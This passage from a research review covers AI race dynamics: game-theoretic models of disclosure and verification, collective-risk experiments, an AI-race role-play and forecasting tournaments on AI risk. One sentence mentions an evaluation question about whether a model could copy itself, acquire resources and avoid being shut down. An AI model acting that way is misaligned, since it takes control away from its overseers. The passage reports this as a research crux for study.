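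*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the best score always wins. In its model of two states, a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate called decisiveness, m. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

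In this model, revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if their capabilities are far apart, but to cut precautions sharply if they are close. When decisiveness is low, the calming effect is larger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, public knowledge can be more dangerous. In the main numerical example, the change comes at m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Keeping all states ignorant of all capabilities is always at least as safe as private knowledge.

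The paper illustrates this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about the number of missiles his factories were making. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But the US went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so learning the truth did not stop a race that had already begun. Their example of harmful disclosure is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose public launch in October 1957 led the US to speed up a programme it had not treated as urgent. These cases show how the mechanism might work, but they don't test the model because they were chosen to fit it.

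The leading AI developers are close together, which is when disclosure is most likely to make them cut corners. But the lead has changed hands every few weeks without settling the contest, which suggests that decisiveness has been low. Recursive self-improvement could raise it if it let a small lead grow by itself. Disclosures that do little harm now, such as OpenAI's publication of training figures, might then become dangerous.

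A lagging developer's hostility towards the leader affects how it will react. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), found that a laggard which is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees to leave one kind of technology alone. Such a bargain can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leading are high, whether it holds depends on the size of the gap between the two developers. Capability data would help them judge whether a bargain is possible.

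Developers may also react in a less calculated way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes an evolutionary model, in which strategies that do well become more common. Some players always behave safely or always unsafely, and others adjust to what their opponent does. Competition in the model can favour conditional unsafe behaviour, and the paper points to fear of falling behind as one cause. If real developers behave like this, a public ranking could make those near the bottom less careful.

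### Information about the danger

Models generally show better results from sharing evidence about how dangerous the technology is. A higher risk makes racing less attractive to everyone, but it can have little effect on behaviour until it passes some level.

*To regulate or not*, a 2019 paper by Han and co-authors, presents an evolutionary model of a development race. Safe developers pay for precautions and move slowly, while unsafe ones avoid that cost, move faster and risk a disaster to themselves. Suppose unsafe work is twice as fast, winning the prize in half the time doubles its value, and precautions cost little compared with the prize. Two developers of the same kind split the prize, and a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one.

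Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 50%. But a developer that is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe until the risk exceeds 83%. An assessment that raised everyone's estimate of the risk from 40% to 70% would make safety better for the pair without giving either developer a reason to behave differently.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the model, splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Telling such firms about the danger again would not be enough,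 since they already take it into account. The paper's remedies include mergers and ways for a firm to commit itself in advance.

Knowing where a danger begins can make it easier to coordinate to avoid it. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, studied agreements to avoid a climate catastrophe that happens once emissions pass a threshold. If countries know where the threshold is, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, a treaty can easily keep them on the safe side. This holds even if they are uncertain how bad the catastrophe would be, but coordination normally collapses if they are uncertain where the threshold is.

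Lecture slides from the LSE (2012) illustrate the reasoning with a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player has £20, ten cheap machines worth 10p each if kept, and ten expensive machines worth £1 each if kept. Each machine contributed pays 5p to every player, including the contributor. Contributing a cheap machine costs a player 10p and returns only 5p, so self-interested players keep everything and end with £31 each. If they all contributed their cheap machines, they would have £35 each.

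Now suppose that a catastrophe will cost every player £15 unless the group contributes at least 150 machines. If each player contributes 15, each ends with £32.50. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute a total of 135 will trigger the catastrophe and end with £22.75, so nobody gains by holding back if the others contribute. If nobody contributes, no single player can reach 150 alone, so that outcome is also stable, and it leaves everyone with £16. The players now have a coordination problem, which a treaty can solve by establishing what each player can expect from the rest.

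This solution fails if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 machines. Within that range, each additional expensive machine costs its owner 95p after the 5p return, but reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15p to the owner. Everyone therefore leaves it to somebody else, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. If scientists narrowed the range to 15 machines, each one would reduce the chance by a fifteenth. That would be worth £1 to its owner, more than the 95p cost, so owners would gain by contributing. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experimental evidence for the same pattern.

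For AI, this is a reason to investigate which capabilities make a catastrophe possible, as well as to estimate how bad it would be. However, there may be no single point at which AI becomes dangerous. Developers can still agree on a capability threshold, but crossing it won't automatically bring disaster, whereas crossing Barrett's would. A developer will respect the threshold only if it expects the others to respond when somebody crosses it, so they must be able to detect a crossing.

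### Information about compliance

Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh deal with this problem. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each step increases a firm's profits but may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the danger outweighs the gain from another step, a firm wants to stop only if its rival also stops.

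This resembles Barrett's uncertain threshold, as if disaster strikes when the technology crosses a line nobody can see. Cooperation can survive here because a firm that takes one more step can lose more than it gains. In the ten-player game, by contrast, most of the harm from holding back a machine fell on other people.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were already frozen. The firm that stops first knows that the other will see this and follow. If the other firm finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to disaster in the meantime. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping alone, so both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

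In one version of the model, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The disaster rate is λ and the discount rate is r. Endless racing can sustain itself if news of a stop arrives at a rate below rα/(λ − α + β). The paper's example uses r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, which gives a threshold of 1/15. If these are yearly rates, endless racing can sustain itself when detection takes more than 15 years on average. With λ = 1, though, a race would end in disaster after one year on average. Less dangerous technologies need faster detection to keep endless racing from sustaining itself.

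Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. If the firms think this very likely, they race until disaster. If they trust each other enough, two rational firms will probably stop. Between these extremes, faster detection can do harm. If the firms plan to stop on the same day, the sooner each can confirm that the other has stopped, the less it loses by continuing until it has checked. If both firms wait to check, neither stops.

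With the same numbers, and only an 8% chance that the rival is the kind that will stop, a joint stopping date can work if detection takes more than about 28 months on average, but not if it takes between about 7 and 28 months. If detection takes less than about seven months, one firm can safely stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow. Partial verification could therefore be worse than very little verification if the firms have no other way to make a joint date binding.

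The second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms change speed at any time instead of stopping for good. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop its technology. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing means advancing at exactly the same speed as safety knowledge. Whether firms will do this depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous it would be to race ahead.

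If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm could do better by changing its own behaviour. Between the two values, the firms can sustain either permanent pacing or racing at every stage. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5), the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 of that speed (g = 0.9), they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research thus makes restraint easier to sustain as well as making the technology safer.

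In a variant of the model, firms can hide their internal progress for a fixed time before deployment. In the middle range, pacing then works only if this delay is short enough, because a firm that secretly races builds a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. With the same values (a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever technology is ahead of safety), raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. Firms that are more worried about disaster can therefore cope with slower disclosure.

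Fudenberg and Koh propose embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, to shorten the delay. Even with short delays, joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model, so transparency makes pacing possible, but the firms must still expect each other to pace.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, since both models are about learning how capable a rival is. But the models differ in what developers can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and have no agreement to keep, so knowing that a rival is close only increases the pressure to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can base their restraint on what they see, which gives each a reason not to cheat. The case for sharing capability data is therefore clearest in these models when developers have already agreed how to respond to it.

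An agreement's design also affects how much a state could improve its chance of winning by defecting first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines this for agreements between states that are verified using AI chips. States might be able to defect suddenly from such an agreement, but according to the paper it would probably be more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead before the others responded.

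That protection may weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which the follower learns partly from the leader. As the follower catches up, it has less left to copy, so a paused leader stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests. Cooperation is possible if the monitoring needed to deter secret work costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

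A pause becomes harder to sustain over time because computing power keeps growing while the frontier stands still. If a secret project would need a year to reach the frontier with today's computers, it might need only six months with twice the computing power. The other country would then have less time to notice and respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is possible only until month 18.9. A longer pause would need either increasingly fast detection or a limit on the growth of computing power.

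## Laboratory experiments and role-play exercises on avoiding a shared danger

Real people are less predictable than the players in these models, who work out their best move and expect everyone else to do the same. Researchers have therefore tested well over a thousand people, mostly students, in groups whose members lose money together unless enough of them pay to prevent it.

### How likely the loss is

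*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the standard design, the collective-risk game. Six people start with €40 each and play ten rounds. Each round, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. They know this probability from the start.

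If everyone pays €2 a round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. Paying is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Of the ten groups that played at each level of risk, none reached the target at 10%, one did at 50% and five did at 90%.

The players' view of the danger affected how much they paid. But half the groups facing a 90% risk still failed, although every member knew the risk and would have been much better off if the group had succeeded.

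### Promises and unequal wealth

Players in that game could not talk to one another, and they all started with the same amount of money. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 240 students that changed both conditions. The target was again €120 and the risk of loss was 50%. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In half the groups it took the same amount from each player. In the others it took €12 from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" ones with €40. All groups had €36 in the fund when players began choosing their own payments.

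Some groups could also make non-binding pledges. After the third and seventh rounds, each player in these groups announced how much they intended to pay. The table gives the number of groups that reached the target.

| Players' money | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups per version, a gap as large as that between two and six successes would occur by chance about one time in 12 even if pledges made no difference. But the players largely kept their pledges. In the unequal groups, they promised an average of €32.60 per group for the last three rounds and paid €31.80.

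In the first free round of the unequal groups, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. The poor did not make up the difference when the rich held back. Players also disagreed about what was fair, as 90% of the poor and 62% of the rich thought the rich should pay more. If AI developers behave similarly, those behind will expect the leader to slow down first, and the leader may not agree.

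Even without pledges, five of the ten equal groups succeeded, whereas only one of ten did at the same 50% risk in the experiment by Milinski and colleagues. The difference may be due to chance, but the automatic payments also changed the incentives. A player who has paid €6 and gives nothing more keeps €17 on average if the group fails, compared with €20 if everyone pays their share. So a compulsory first step may make later voluntary ones more likely.

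*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a later rerun of the 90% game in which players started with sums from €20 to €60. The poorer players contributed a disproportionate share, as in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* supports the finding that communication helps, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication had no effect on determined free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep paying after their group had fallen behind. An assessment might similarly encourage developers that are already inclined to hold back, without changing what the others do.

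### Where the danger begins

All these groups knew exactly how much they had to contribute to prevent the loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested uncertainty about that amount separately from uncertainty about the size of the loss. Groups cooperated about as well when they didn't know the size of the loss as when they did, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much they had to contribute.

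Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty groups could tolerate. Their 500 students played the ten-player game from the LSE lecture slides, with cheap and expensive contributions, but in euros. Players first proposed a non-binding group target and made a non-binding pledge, then made a single payment. A computer drew the threshold at random from a range known to everyone in advance. If the group fell short, every player lost €15. The average threshold was always 150 contributions, and only the width of the range varied.

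The slides' reasoning implies that cooperation can hold only if the range is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive contribution. Here the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 contributions.

| Threshold | Width of range | Results for ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 were certain to avoid it, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
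| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 1 reduced the risk by 7%, the rest not at all | 18% |

All 50 groups agreed on how bad the catastrophe would be, because the rules stated it. Whether they avoided it depended on how precisely they knew the point at which it would begin. Widening the range in which that point could lie from 10 to 20 was enough to reduce a fair chance of safety to none. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had faced a narrow range said they had mostly used their pledges to show what they were going to do, while those who had faced a wide range said they had mostly used them to get others to pay.

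This suggests that, for AI, agreeing on where a danger begins helps more in avoiding it than agreeing that it is grave. Developers who all signed a statement that some future model could be catastrophic might keep building, each hoping that the next model would not be catastrophic.

The same formula also shows a limit to that conclusion. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, the critical width would be 100, and cooperation could in theory survive even the widest range in the experiment. A large enough loss can therefore make up for a poorly known threshold. The 2012 experiment tested doubt about the size of a loss, not the effect of learning that the loss is many times larger than everyone had supposed. A developer that came to believe its next model might kill everyone would be in the second situation, but to hold back, it would still have to expect the others to do the same.

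Other researchers have mostly confirmed that uncertainty about the threshold reduces cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment with 240 people in groups of six. Each person had $40 and stood to lose 90% of what remained if the group's contributions fell short of a target. Some groups knew that the target was $120, some did not, and others received an early warning that narrowed the range of possible targets. Uncertainty again reduced cooperation. A precise warning helped, though not reliably, and a vague one did not help.

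It is less clear whether people need to know the exact threshold or only the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews earlier experiments, some of which found that groups did better when they knew how probable each possible threshold was than when they knew nothing about it, while others found no significant difference. This matters for AI because an assessment may only be able to offer probabilities.

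People can also be unsure when the danger will arrive. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, found that players who didn't know when they had to meet the target responded more to one another's contributions, and that contributions became more polarised. Because players in such a group respond to one another, the outcome depends heavily on how the first contributors behave.

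### An experiment on an AI race

At least one experiment has simulated an AI race with human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played online as companies competing in pairs. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the two companies split if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings, and this was more likely the more often it had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%.

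The researchers preregistered the predictions that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then searched for other patterns and found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. If the companies were level and a player had just chosen safety, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next.

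The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. Players who were behind did choose unsafe development more often, but the effect of position is only just statistically significant in the full analysis, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. All these patterns came from searching the data afterwards, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

The rules help to explain why a higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses safety, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize instead of half of it. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one round brings only a 10% chance of a setback. Players could know all about the danger and still have a good reason to run a little of it, after which the rival had a reason to follow. But the setback harmed only the company that suffered it. The experiment therefore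 shows how people behave when recklessness is dangerous to themselves, and leaves open whether they would behave differently if it endangered their rivals too. (The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, partly funded the work.)

### Role-play exercises

Laboratory games leave out most of what governments and companies do, such as spying, poaching staff and negotiating in private. Role-play exercises include these, but researchers cannot control what happens in them. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) designed one such exercise, Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, they review 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

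Four teams usually play the US and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides its AI research among possible projects. The teams decide without knowing one another's choices and can keep some of their actions secret. A facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The teams are racing to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys this AI must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

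Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from universities, think tanks, training courses, insurers and AI companies. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many players therefore arrived with a fairly similar view of the danger, and in almost every game at least one team championed safety.

The teams still raced. Companies spent much of their time urging governments to take safety seriously, but neglected it themselves until the last moment. Teams regularly stole one another's research. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or build the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources secretly broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying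 team the choice of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever chose to wait.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that games often went better when players paused before anyone had built the most advanced systems and used the time to check that the technology was safe. The best outcomes came from years of trust-building and treaties with thorough verification. If the same is true outside the game, an assessment that arrives when a company is about to release its most powerful model will probably be too late to affect the decision.

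These observations are hypotheses rather than measurements. The three facilitators who designed and ran the game also wrote the paper, partly from memory, as they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They seldom give exact counts, and instead use terms such as "a few" and "usually". They also did not assign some groups to receive a joint assessment and others to go without one, which would have been the obvious way to test whether it helps.

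Some of the results also follow from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, and governments usually fell behind. To jolt the players, they made technical progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, although actual progress turned out closer to the game's than they had foreseen. After a treaty, the facilitator might ask each team in private whether it would comply or defect, which could itself suggest cheating. The players, mostly from Europe and the US, were also less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, so the game is weak evidence about how China would respond to an agreement.

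### From students to AI developers

Group size is the smallest difficulty in applying these results to AI. The experiments had six or ten players, which is about the number of companies near the frontier, and neither a laboratory group nor the AI industry has an authority that can force everyone to contribute. What others are doing probably matters in AI development too, since it mattered in games with quite different rules.

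A larger problem is that everyone in the collective-risk games learned after each round exactly what the others had paid, so a broken promise was obvious. AI developers can hide their progress until release, so pledges should help them less than they helped Tavoni and colleagues' groups, unless somebody can check that the pledges are kept. Repeated dealings might partly compensate for this. The students in the threshold experiment made only one payment, whereas AI companies will deal with each other again over the next model and can stop cooperating with one that cheats.

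The stakes in AI development differ from those in the experiments in kind as well as size. A student who pays €2 into a fund doesn't make the other five stronger, but a developer that delays a model may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and its managers have to answer to shareholders. Developers who fear advanced AI believe they face both a prize for finishing first and the risk of a shared catastrophe. The AI race experiment included only the prize, and the collective-risk games included only the catastrophe. Success rates of seven or eight groups in ten are therefore probably too optimistic for AI, though nobody has tested by how much.

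Finally, crossing the threshold in the laboratory brought automatic punishment, but crossing an agreed capability threshold in AI would not. Barrett and Dannenberg doubted that better science alone would keep countries from crossing a climate threshold, because early warnings can be false, too imprecise or too late to act on. Where the threshold stays uncertain, they recommended that countries enforce limits on one another, for example through trade restrictions. For AI, the equivalent might be refusing to sell chips to any developer that crossed the agreed threshold.

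## Forecasting studies: how well groups foresee AI and whether they come to agree

Players in the collective-risk games knew from the instructions how likely they were to lose their money, but AI developers must rely on forecasts. A forecast can coordinate them only if it is roughly right and they accept it. A group can agree on a date that turns out to be wrong by decades. Half the group may also reject a correct forecast, and then nobody can be confident that the others will act on it.

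The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament measured both accuracy and agreement. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute asked 169 people about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were specialists in those fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events up to about two years ahead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which superforecasters' advantage persisted for several years. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn bonuses for being persuasive.

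### The record on near-term questions

By late 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those outcomes with the forecasts. The table covers three of the 38 questions.

| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
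| First AI gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 | 2035 | July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance of coming so soon, and experts 8.6%. Language models also beat most participants' expectations on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these four questions, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

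Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists may simply expect their own technology to advance faster than outsiders do, so the experts' better forecasts on AI are weak evidence that they understood it better.

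Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did worse than two simple methods, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such methods. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but still didn't beat extending the trend. These results give some reason to pool separate judgements and to check the pooled forecast against the trend.

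### Panels, scenarios and surveys

The institute has since set up a panel of AI scientists, company staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, which it surveys regularly. In November and December 2025 it asked them how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

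This example is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems. According to a remark below the institute's post, the four previous leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those models combined.

The following spring, the panel's forecast for a different measure also soon looked cautious. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*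 (2026) that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year.

The panel's median forecasts also imply an odd slowdown. The median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Taken together, the medians have task length growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months, then taking up to four years to grow from 3.4 to eight, although each step is about 1.2 doublings. The two medians may come from different people, so no single respondent need have expected this slowdown, and treating a set of medians as one coherent forecast can mislead.

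The panel counted a system as artificial general intelligence only if it outperformed professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

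Even a careful survey can go wrong in its wording. In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute presented scenarios of AI progress and asked panellists to predict how the panel would later vote on them. An expected share of votes differs from a probability, because somebody who is 60% sure that progress will be slow may expect nearly everyone to vote "slow". Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed the mistake, and the institute revised its report.

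Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it did. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. When the group graded the scenario's first months in early 2026, it estimated that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as the scenario described. By then, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved their AGI forecasts later. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, they moved them back towards earlier dates in early 2026 because of rapid progress at Anthropic. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made the group's forecasts slightly earlier again in August. A developer that had tied its plans to these dates would have had to revise them repeatedly, in both directions, within about 18 months.

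The group's original model used METR's task lengths to estimate when an "automated coder" would arrive, so any error in measuring AI's present ability carries over into the forecast. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than write code without it.

Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people than panels do, but require much less thought from each person. In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. But it gave a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. The two descriptions mean nearly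 the same thing, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

Grace and her colleagues also asked what pace of progress would be best for humanity's future. About 35% of respondents preferred a slower pace than the current one, 38% a faster one and 27% no change. So in 2023 researchers did not agree that AI should slow down. That result is now old, and the people who signed the employees' statement in 2026 had seen far more capable models.

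### Months of argument and little movement

Participants in the 2022 tournament had unusually good reasons to listen to each other, since they had four months and their earnings depended partly on how persuasive they were, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of it causing extinction at 3%, while the median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years.

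This would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, because each side should then have counted the other's considered opinion as evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for support for what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In line with this, the participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

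Some participants offered more ordinary explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They said they had argued in written threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and worked in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

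A follow-up in April and May 2023 dealt with most of these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The two sides met in video calls, most of them with a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views. This method is called adversarial collaboration. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

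The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 came out, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap.

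Their answers to other questions are more revealing.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
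| When will AI displace humans as the main force that determines the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century and similar amounts of harm over a thousand years. They disagreed about how quickly capable AI would lead to that harm. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

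Rosenberg and colleagues hoped to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the longer term. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether METR or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

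The study deliberately recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly, so it can't show how far ordinary experts would move. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, also recommended some of the concerned participants. The method seems to do somewhat better in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers, often that they had learned when each theory applied without abandoning their own. These are people's own accounts of their open-mindedness, so they call for a little caution.

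So far, a good record on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term view to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimate of any long-term risk, so neither the sceptics nor the worried participants can dismiss the other group as bad forecasters.

Experts and superforecasters have converged more on how much AI will matter, which is much easier to agree on than whether it may kill everyone. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute's panel rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 panellists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months. Nobody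 had organised a debate between them, so new AI models and news about them probably contributed more to the change than argument did.

### Why the same evidence can leave people apart

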